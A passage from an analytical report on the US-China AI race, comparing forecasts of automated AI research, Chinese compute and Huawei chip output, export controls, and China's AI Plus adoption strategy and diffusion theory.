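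The outcome in 2030 is the hardest to predict. China's compute would need to grow about 60 percent faster than America's each year to draw level by then, or nearly 40 percent faster to reach half of America's total. Factories planned now could begin production around 2029, so decisions that both governments make in the next year or two would matter, including how strictly America enforces its chip controls. *China's Path to Advanced Chipmaking Machines by 2030, According to Nvidia CEO* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is confident that China can make the most advanced chips by 2030. Huang wants permission to sell Nvidia's chips in China, and the same report notes that there is no public evidence of the more advanced lithography machine that China's main manufacturer has reportedly developed. Lin's 20 percent figure also applies to roughly this date. China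 could lead in 2030, but it is not the most likely leader.

To catch up by 2035, China needs to outgrow America by only about 25 percent a year, and most of its other strengths have time to matter. In the same online debate, an analyst who works on chip export policy and strongly supports the controls agreed that China could probably catch up significantly in chipmaking after 2035, but thought this much less likely before then. Another participant cited an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. If the controls are strictly enforced, China might still be short of domestically made chips in 2035. The export-policy analyst adds that an American lead in AI in the meantime could help American companies design better chips and data centres, which would delay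 China's catch-up. Even so, a forecaster who expects automated research in 2035 should give China and America similar weight, and should treat grids, universities and factories as important.

### What the move to 2027 does to the argument

In 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved steadily earlier, away from the dates it says favour China. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again in August. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, still gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, everyone who worked on the update thought it would likely arrive in 2027.

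If they are right, most of the catch-up view is irrelevant to who automates AI research first. Its supporters could be right about Chinese chips in 2035 and still be wrong about who gets there first. The export controls rest on the same reasoning. Wang explains that it barely matters if the controls push Chinese companies to invent alternatives, as long as the competition ends before those alternatives are ready.

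There are good reasons not to drop the later cases. Under the group's most aggressive model, the acceleration implied by METR's estimate had less than a 4 percent chance, so either the model was badly wrong or the estimate is too high. METR itself would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's total speed-up. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028, so it is about as likely to come later. Other forecasters have been slower to shorten their timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical of the shorter dates. AI could also arrive later than all of these forecasts if American companies deliberately slowed down, and a slowdown that didn't bind China would give it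 some of the time it needs to catch up.

Wang doubts that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain a permanent advantage, because Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow, just as other countries followed America in building the atomic bomb. In his view, the contest would continue after 2027, and electricity, manufacturing and talent would still matter. The AI Futures Project thinks the leader could use its automated researchers to pull away before a rival builds its own superintelligence. The 2027 case rules out a lasting Chinese recovery only if the leader does pull away, and there is much less evidence about that than about the date.

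### Catching up with American chips

China could get close to America sooner, without relying on Chinese chip factories. In Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, China still makes too few chips, but its models are only a few months behind America's. In that scenario, the US government has relaxed its chip controls and poorly enforced the rules on chipmaking machines. Chinese companies rent compute overseas, distil American models, and use those models to speed up their own research. Anthropic says in the paper's introduction that these companies might overtake America, but in the scenario itself they only reach near-parity.

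Some of this has already happened. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia, and that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that America bans from sale to China. It also cites a US criminal case over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. America's November 2026 rule on remote access is aimed at the training in South-East Asia, so the scenario now requires either weak enforcement of that rule or a change of policy.

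Of the policies that affect America's lead, direct chip sales to China matter most. Alexander summarises projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and about 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If America allowed sales of the advanced chip then under discussion, it would add only about twice as much. The institute favours strict controls, and its projections cover new chips, not each country's total. At the AI Futures Project's growth rates, a twofold advantage amounts to a lead of only about seven months.

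A US decision to allow chip sales could therefore do more to bring China to parity by 2028 than a decade of investment in lithography. That parity would be less secure, because China would depend on the United States continuing to allow the sales. If American compute kept tripling each year and a new ban stopped China from adding any, a twofold American advantage would become sixfold in a year.

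## The view that China competes on the use of AI

Chan sees Chinese officials and companies as more interested in making models cheap to run, getting more people and firms to use them, and building them into cars, robots and other machines than in a race to AGI. He thinks that judging China by how close its best models or chips come to America's, as in the views described so far, overlooks most of what it is doing. He told Congress in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and a race to AGI.

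JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), from the bank's geopolitics centre, describes America as betting that the best models will bring a lead no rival can overcome, and China as betting that wide adoption will matter more in the end. The case for China's bet depends on price. JPMorganChase argues that in most real jobs, a model that is 90 percent as capable as the best but much cheaper will win, because more firms and government offices can afford it. Their use then produces data and feedback that help developers improve the next version.

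If this view is right, a forecast based on the quality of China's best model misses most of the country's influence. Knowing that the best Chinese model is six months behind barely helps predict how many Chinese factories and hospitals will use AI in 2030, or how much more they will get done with it.

People who hold this view disagree about how well China's strategy is working. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) claims that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI. Arcesati is more cautious because many of the government agencies and state-owned companies that are supposed to adopt AI are rigid and not very good with technology. Choyleva's *China is betting on spreading AI* (2026) argues that China can pursue frontier models and wide use at the same time.

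Chan's case is strongest for physical machines. The Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese robot makers can use the suppliers that already serve the country's electric car, phone and battery industries. American companies still lead in self-driving technology and in the AI models that control robots, but Chan argues that they may struggle to manufacture at China's scale.

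### Ding's theory of diffusion

Much of the theory behind this view comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can raise productivity in almost every industry. He argues that a country gains much more power by spreading such a technology through its whole economy than by inventing it first. Spreading it takes a long time. In a *South China Morning Post* interview excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding notes that electrification raised American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo, because it needed other inventions first, such as steam turbines.

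Ding thinks the countries that succeed are those that train large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the First Industrial Revolution, mechanics' institutes did this with evening lectures, and in the computer age universities did it with computer science degrees. In *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo, 2025), he said that past leadership depended less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on the links between it and places like Iowa City.

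In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), Ding uses the Soviet Union as his example of a country that was good at inventing technology but slow to adopt it. By 1970 it spent a larger share of national income on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But in one international comparison of nine fields of technology, it ranked first for pioneering new methods and last for adopting them. Ding adds that American officials who looked only at Soviet inventions badly overestimated their rival.

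Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that assessments of China's rise give too much weight to its inventions. China ranked 83rd on a United Nations index of access to and use of digital technology, 67 places below the United States. Its businesses had been slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots. High-speed rail and mobile payments spread quickly, but he regards them as exceptions.

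For AI, Ding counted the universities that could train an average AI engineer, including any with at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones qualified. The count is now out of date because far more of the top researchers who trained in China stay there, so more Chinese universities would probably qualify today. The method also favours a country that spreads its researchers over many campuses.

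Ding therefore supports only half of the view that China is winning by using AI. He agrees that use matters more than invention, and in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) he argued that America is preparing for the wrong race. But he thinks America is well placed to win the race to use AI if its government stops doing things that harm its chances, such as turning away Chinese students.

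Ding's critics raise two problems for forecasting. In *Book Review Roundtable • Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei, Solingen and colleagues, 2025), David Kang objects that China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per person to catch up. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy is still about 65 percent as large as America's. Japan's economy reached 71 percent in the 1990s, with output per person at about 85 percent of the American level. Another reviewer, Victor Seow, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption, a question that matters for China's official AI targets.

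### What AI Plus asks for

If Ding is right about China's weakness, AI Plus is aimed at the right problem. The text from China's State Council covers six fields:

- Science and technology, including AI models and shared datasets for research.
- Industry, from factory design and production to crop breeding and farm machinery.
- Consumption, which includes AI phones, connected cars, home robots and digital assistants.
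- People's livelihoods, such as tutoring, medical diagnosis and company for the elderly.
- Governance, including public services, government tenders, disaster warnings and policing.
- Global cooperation, mainly open-source technology and help for developing countries.

China aims for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Its goal for 2035, which has no numerical target, is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

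The text does not specify whether the percentages refer to people, companies or devices. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, found no guidance on how to measure them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* takes the first target to mean that over 70 percent of people in China will use AI as a daily necessity, with AI spreading as fast as mobile payments did from 2015 to 2018. Its translation further widens the category by adding "other applications" to the devices and agents.

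The target is very ambitious if it refers to people. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that only 15.4 percent of China's working-age population used generative AI. To reach 70 percent, China would have to more than quadruple that share in about two years. The United Arab Emirates, which had the highest share of any country in early 2026, was at 70.1 percent, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The target is much easier if it refers to devices. The State Council's examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables, so manufacturers could get a long way towards 70 percent by putting an AI assistant into every new product, even if nobody used it.

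Arcesati regards the numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. The NDRC, the economic planning ministry, coordinates the programme, and every region and government department must carry it out in a way that suits local conditions. The section on implementation sets no penalties or reporting dates. Companies mostly get encouragement and support, such as pilot sites, better datasets, government purchases and tolerance for failed trials.

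More detailed plans for particular industries have followed. The NDRC and the energy regulator wrote the plan for energy, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025). The plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated, calls for officials to select 1,000 benchmark companies. This target is easier to check than a penetration rate, but officials could meet it even if most small factories used no AI.

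### How much AI China uses

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three surveys of AI use and finds that they contradict each other. The software company SAS put China well ahead in 2024, the consultancy McKinsey found almost no difference in March 2025, and Microsoft put America well ahead in November 2025. The table also includes CSIS's figures for factory robots. The last row divides them by the working-age populations that CSIS's other numbers imply.

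| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 | 83% | 65% |
| Survey respondents using AI, March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Working-age people using generative AI, 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| The same, in millions of people | 150 | 58 |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |
| Factory robots per 1,000 working-age people, 2024 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

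The surveys differ partly because they count different things. In the SAS survey, an organisation can count as a user of generative AI even if it does very little with it. When SAS asked in the same survey whether organisations had fully implemented AI, American ones were slightly ahead. Microsoft counts individuals, including anyone who used a generative AI product just once in the period.

Microsoft's figures also have a weakness that matters especially for China. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that they rely partly on data from over a billion Windows devices, which Microsoft adjusts to account for other devices. Many Chinese people go online mainly by phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats a warning that coverage is limited in parts of China. Undercounting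 is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two countries' shares, however, because Microsoft would have to be missing about four in ten Chinese users for the shares to be equal.

The American share has also kept growing, from 31.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 33.0 percent in the second, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the latest Microsoft report. China was not among the top 25 countries in the first quarter, so its share was below Italy's 30.2 percent. The Wire China (2026) gives 16.3 percent for China in 2025, but this may be a mix-up, because Microsoft's average for the whole world in the second half of that year was also 16.3 percent.

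The Wire China argues that the problem is a lack of demand. Over 90 percent of Chinese people are online and have plenty of good AI products to choose from, yet the leading Chinese models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones. During Chinese New Year in February 2026, technology companies tried to win users with cash gifts, and Alibaba's AI agent brought in so many orders that bubble tea shops could not keep up. China's market regulator then told the companies to curb their promotions. User numbers from such campaigns may be a poor guide to how many people will keep using AI once the gifts stop.

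There are also signs of enthusiasm. Manila Bulletin's *The rapid embrace of AI in China* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes crowds in Beijing and Shenzhen in March 2026 who wanted engineers to help them install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their laptops. One human resources manager hoped it would screen job applicants for her and worried about falling behind. But AI would be expected to arrive first in Beijing and Shenzhen, and Ding's test is whether it reaches small businesses in an inland province such as Qinghai.

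China's clearest lead is in robots. In 2024 it had five times as many factory robots as the United States and installed 54 percent of the world's new ones, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*, a summary of Stanford's AI Index. This is a much better record than Ding's account of slow adoption would suggest. However, most of the fivefold lead comes from China's size. China had only about 16 percent more robots per working-age person, and it also has a larger manufacturing industry. Many factory robots repeat a programmed movement and use no AI in the modern sense. The robots give China a good base for AI in manufacturing, but none of the surveys measures how many factories use it.

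China is weaker in cloud computing, which companies use to rent software and computing power over the internet. CSIS notes that Chinese firms have been relatively slow to adopt it, and that this makes it harder to roll out and update AI across many of them. A bank or factory that keeps its data on its own machines needs someone to install each new system there, and Ding thinks China has too few engineers for that kind of work.

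Overall, the evidence does not show that China is ahead in the use of AI. It probably has more users than any other country because it has so many people, and it leads in the machines that AI may soon control. Americans seem to use generative AI more per person.

### Productivity is harder to find

None of these figures shows that AI has made either country richer. Robot counts measure only what factories bought. Microsoft's measure counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with one all day. Arcesati suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a better measure of success than the number of robots deployed.

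There is little evidence of that kind so far. JPMorganChase reported in May 2026 that the productivity gains investors are counting on had not yet appeared in the American economy as a whole. The delay is consistent with Ding's account, since electricity also took decades to show results. But if the gains from AI take that long, it will not be possible to judge by 2027 or 2030 whether China's strategy has worked, even if the country meets its adoption targets.

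Which country benefits first may depend on which tasks AI turns out to do well. JPMorganChase expects China's lead in robotics to help Chinese manufacturing, while the United States has more to gain in services such as healthcare, which makes up nearly a fifth of the US economy. Today's best AI is software that does office work, which favours the United States until robots become much more capable.

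China may also choose to limit some of the gains. Two Chinese court rulings have stopped companies from dismissing workers because of AI, and official youth unemployment was 16.9 percent in March 2026, about twice the American rate. If a factory installs AI and keeps all its workers, output per worker rises only if the factory can sell more goods. JPMorganChase points out that even a modest improvement in China's huge state-owned companies would significantly affect the economy, but Arcesati expects those companies to be among the organisations that find the change difficult.

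### Would a lead in AI research outweigh all this?

Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own research have a strong objection to the diffusion view. They expect one country to reach a decisive capability within a few years, giving it a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. Ding calls this scenario an "innovation sprint". If they are right, a country that spent those years putting weaker models into factories and government offices would have prioritized the wrong thing.

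Automated research would also undermine the most important point of Ding's theory. Factories were slow to adopt electricity partly because engineers had to redesign them. Unlike electricity, a sufficiently capable AI model could do the engineers' work. If AI can adapt itself to each business, a shortage of trained engineers matters less. The country with the best models and the most chips to run them may then also spread AI fastest, which would turn America's lead in research into a lead in use.

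User numbers allow a rough estimate of how large a research lead the United States would need to get the same total benefit from AI as China. By Microsoft's 2025 figures, China had 2.6 times as many users as the United States, so American models would have to be worth 2.6 times as much to each user. In JPMorganChase's example of a Chinese model that is 90 percent as good, the American one is worth only about 1.1 times as much. A few months of ordinary progress will rarely make one model worth more than twice as much as another in everyday work, but a year or two of progress at several times the usual speed could easily do so. The estimate assumes that Chinese and American users do equally valuable things with the same model, which favors China because the average American worker produces more.

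Ding replies that AI competition will last decades and has no obvious finish line. Even clever models need other inventions and reorganised workplaces before they raise productivity. A hospital has to change its procedures before an AI system can treat its patients, and better robot designs are of little use without factories to build them. China is strong in this kind of manufacturing. JPMorganChase also expects China to develop models comparable to Anthropic's Mythos eventually, in which case an American lead would be temporary.

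Recent evidence, including from programming, supports both sides. Microsoft reports that uploads of code to GitHub, the main website where programmers share their work, rose 78 percent in the year to early 2026. Code contributions linked to AI agents rose 28-fold in ten months. Better models changed programming very quickly, without requiring a new generation of engineers. But the share of working-age Americans who used AI rose by only three percentage points between late 2025 and early 2026. A big improvement in models may therefore transform digital work within months but take far longer to reach clinics and building sites.

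The reply is therefore much more convincing for the economy as a whole than for software, cyberattacks or AI research itself, where a new model can be useful as soon as its developer finishes it. A forecaster who expects automated research in 2027 and thinks the leader will then gain a permanent lead should give AI Plus very little weight. If progress is slower or rivals keep copying the leader, China's use of AI deserves more weight than a comparison of the best models suggests. It still deserves less than the Stimson Center gives it, because China's supposed lead in deployment does not appear in most of the surveys.

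Better measurements would narrow the disagreement. A survey could ask companies in both countries the same question, such as what share of their staff rely on AI every week, and include small firms far from the big cities. Data on the computing power each country devotes to serving its own users would reflect both how many people use AI and how heavily they use it. Evidence of productivity would have to come from comparing industries. If output per worker grew faster in the Chinese industries that adopted the most AI than in the rest, and the difference was larger than in America, that would strongly support China's approach. The official penetration rate will help little unless the NDRC publishes a definition before it announces a result.

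The dispute about automated research has to be tested differently, by measuring how long Chinese developers take to match an American company's models once that company has automated most of its research. If they still need only a few months, wide use could decide which country gains more, but if they need years, cheap and popular models probably won't make up the difference.

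## How much computing power China can build

Whether China tries to match America's best models or to put cheaper ones into every factory, it needs chips to train and run them. Chinese developers have four sources: chips that Chinese companies make, legal imports, unlawful imports, and capacity they rent in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each one separately, up to about the end of 2025:

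| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Unlawful imports | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted worldwide, or 9 percent without the rented chips.

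Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. About half of this compute comes from 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but its memory is so fast that it may run trained models better than an H100. The table therefore understates how useful these chips are for serving customers.

ChinaTalk's figures for Chinese production come mostly from company reports and Epoch AI's data. Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents, and nine smaller companies made the rest. The number of chips is fairly certain, but it is still unclear whether they perform as well as their makers claim.

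The estimate of unlawful imports is much less reliable. ChinaTalk ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time drawing its inputs from ranges based on press reports and known cases. News of a single criminal case raised the central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, so another could easily change it again.

Rented capacity is the largest source of computing power and the least certain. The estimate starts from data centres known to serve Chinese companies, mostly in South-East Asia, and adds an allowance for those that nobody has identified. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on chips so far away. That seems wrong, because Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in South-East Asia.

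The range for the total is probably too wide. Its low end is the sum of the four low estimates and its high end is the sum of the four high ones, which would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

Two other figures support the total. A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, estimated it from the compute that Chinese models need and also got roughly 2.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). An H100 runs at about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers, so if the government counted that way, China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents within its borders, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. If it counted 8-bit calculations,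 the figure would be half as large.

### The export controls since 2022

The American controls have changed about once a year, and most versions left something that Chinese companies could still get:

| Date | What the United States restricted | What remained available |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips | Nvidia's A800 and H800, which had slower links |
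| October 2023 | Fast arithmetic, much more strictly | Nvidia's H20 |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | Anything shipped before the end of the month |
| April 2025 | The H20, which now needed a licence | Chips in data centres abroad |
| November 2026 | Large-scale rental of chips to Chinese companies | Small amounts of rented compute |

The month between the announcement of the memory controls and their deadline gave China time to stockpile. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China in that month. China built up about 13 million stacks in all, and Huawei has been using them since.

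The Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

The November 2026 rule closes the largest remaining gap. Suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence to provide advanced American chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one towards the limit. Data centres already above it have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing access to American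 chips.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said the rule was meant to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Chinese companies rent over a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's count abroad, but they will probably not lose all of it, because the US government can grant licences and has to find out who the customers are. It may also hold back to protect relations with Beijing. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on one supplier to avoid a "blow up" with China.

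### Huawei's output in 2026, step by step

The controls leave China increasingly dependent on its own chips, and most of those come from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026. It calculates this from the number of chips each source of memory can support, because memory is Huawei's scarcest input.

The table multiplies these numbers by each chip's speed. The Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the older 910C at 0.76 of an H100.

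| Chip | Where the memory comes from | Chips | Speed (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, more plentiful memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from earlier years | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 867,000 |

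This comes within 2 percent of Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. The comparison then takes three steps:

1. Huawei makes 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 5.9 million, or about a quarter as many.
2. The average Huawei chip is worth 0.59 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip 3.9, so Huawei's are about a seventh as fast.
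3. A quarter of the chips at a seventh of the speed gives Huawei just under 4 percent of Nvidia's compute.

Huawei's output is at most 6 percent of Nvidia's, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. McGuire's forecast from a year earlier, of at most about 4 percent, looks accurate.

The newer 950 scores lower than the 910C partly because Huawei made it smaller. A chip's calculations take place on pieces of silicon called dies, and larger dies are more likely to contain defects. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process is less mature, so Huawei shrank each die from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. The comparison also favours the 910C because Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed, since it can't do 8-bit calculations directly.

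Outsiders can't easily check the chip count. Huawei says customers have installed over 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, that makes at least 384,000 chips, about 40 percent of the 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026. The rest could be in smaller systems, so Huawei's figure is consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm it.

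These figures probably understate Huawei's disadvantage in training models. Its software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. The system it plans to ship by the end of 2026 will connect up to 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But distant chips in such a system exchange data more slowly than neighbouring ones, and Huawei doesn't publish the figures needed to tell how much this matters.

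Huawei is more competitive at running trained models, which often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. Huawei's 950DT reads its memory half as fast as Nvidia's B300. If it also costs about half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, customers get about the same memory speed per dollar from either company.

### Memory now, chip speed later

About 40 percent of Huawei's compute in 2026 depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out that year. After that, Huawei will rely mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. At the end of 2025, CXMT was starting only 5,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) of this memory a month. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

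Even with that growth, Chinese memory would support only about 1 million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei might therefore make hardly more compute in 2028 than in 2026. Epoch AI splits the difference between the two companies into two parts, counting only the Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
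|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73× | 11× |
| Compute for each gigabyte of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |

The memory shortage eases quickly as CXMT expands, while Nvidia's chips pull further ahead of China's. Epoch AI describes this as a shift from memory to chip speed as the main limit, but by its figures memory is still a slightly bigger limit than speed in 2028. Speed would become the bigger limit in 2029 if both trends continued.

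The 1 percent figure could be too low, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's published plans that it would keep making them. But in September 2026 Huawei announced an Ascend 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR for the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 950 also comes in DT and PR versions. If the 960PR, like the 950PR, uses the slower but more plentiful memory, Huawei could make far more chips than its supply of high-bandwidth memory allows, though they would be less suitable for some work.

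Chip speed is harder to fix. Without EUV machines, SMIC can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this advantage until 2030. Huawei can put more dies in larger packages, but these cost more and fail more often, and Nvidia is enlarging its packages too.

In July 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that the best Western chips were three times as fast as the best Chinese ones, down from about ten times in 2018. Epoch AI now puts the gap at nearly sevenfold and expects it to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. Part of the increase comes from a change in measurement. The older figure compares speeds on 16-bit calculations, while the newer one uses 4-bit calculations, which Nvidia's latest chips handle especially well and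 which developers increasingly use.

Huawei has responded by designing its next chips for these shorter numbers. It now plans a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) accounts for the new plan and still forecasts that Huawei will remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

### Huawei's plan for 2030

In the long term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and signals travel a shorter distance. Huawei is starting with phone chips and reports that the first one, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per unit area and uses 41 percent less power. The first Ascend chip with the technique is due in 2030.

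Phone chips are much easier to start with because they are small and stay cool. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone-sized dies work, but only 12 percent of full-sized AI dies would work with the same density of defects. A stack needs two working dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1 percent of the AI stacks, before counting mistakes in joining the dies. China has long experience in packaging chips and can still buy much of the equipment for joining two layers. Adding a third layer would depend more on equipment that America restricts.

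Nvidia plans to stack logic in 2028, with much denser layers than Huawei's. By then its chips could have nearly four times as many transistors per unit area as Huawei's. LogicFolding might help Huawei in the 2030s, but it comes too late to affect a forecast for 2027 or 2028.

Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, up to 20 times its 2026 output but still less than Nvidia will make this year.

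### Why another estimate reaches 5 million chips

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, more than three times Epoch AI's figure for all Ascend chips. They based this on the capacity of SMIC's factories, which they expected to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Huawei would need only a third of that capacity to make millions of dies a month, and it was also building its own factories.

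But the figure of 5 million assumes that Huawei can get enough high-bandwidth memory for every die, which Patel and colleagues did not expect. They forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips using Chinese memory alone, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000.

Patel and colleagues did underestimate how well Huawei would cope with the shortage. They thought it couldn't make even 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign memory, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed a chip around slower memory anyway, and Epoch AI expects that chip to account for half of Huawei's production. The stockpile of foreign memory also seems to have lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected.

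Even the high figure would leave China well behind. Five million 910Cs equal 3.8 million H100-equivalents, about a sixth of Nvidia's output in 2026. Still, the high figure explains why Beijing used trade talks to ask Washington to relax the controls on memory, and did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### Counting chips from space

Satellite images give some idea of where chips go and whether they are switched on, which production figures can't show. Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI used such images to study a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China.

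Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment on the roofs. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much computing equipment a building can hold. Buildings in one part of the campus had too few cooling towers for AI chips, so they left those out. The other four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of equipment.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which describes the site building by building, assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are full, the rate reported for the area. That leaves 170 megawatts in use.

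The images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from the chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together have the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate depends on Huawei using its own chips, because a building full of Nvidia chips would look much the same from above and could hold far more compute.

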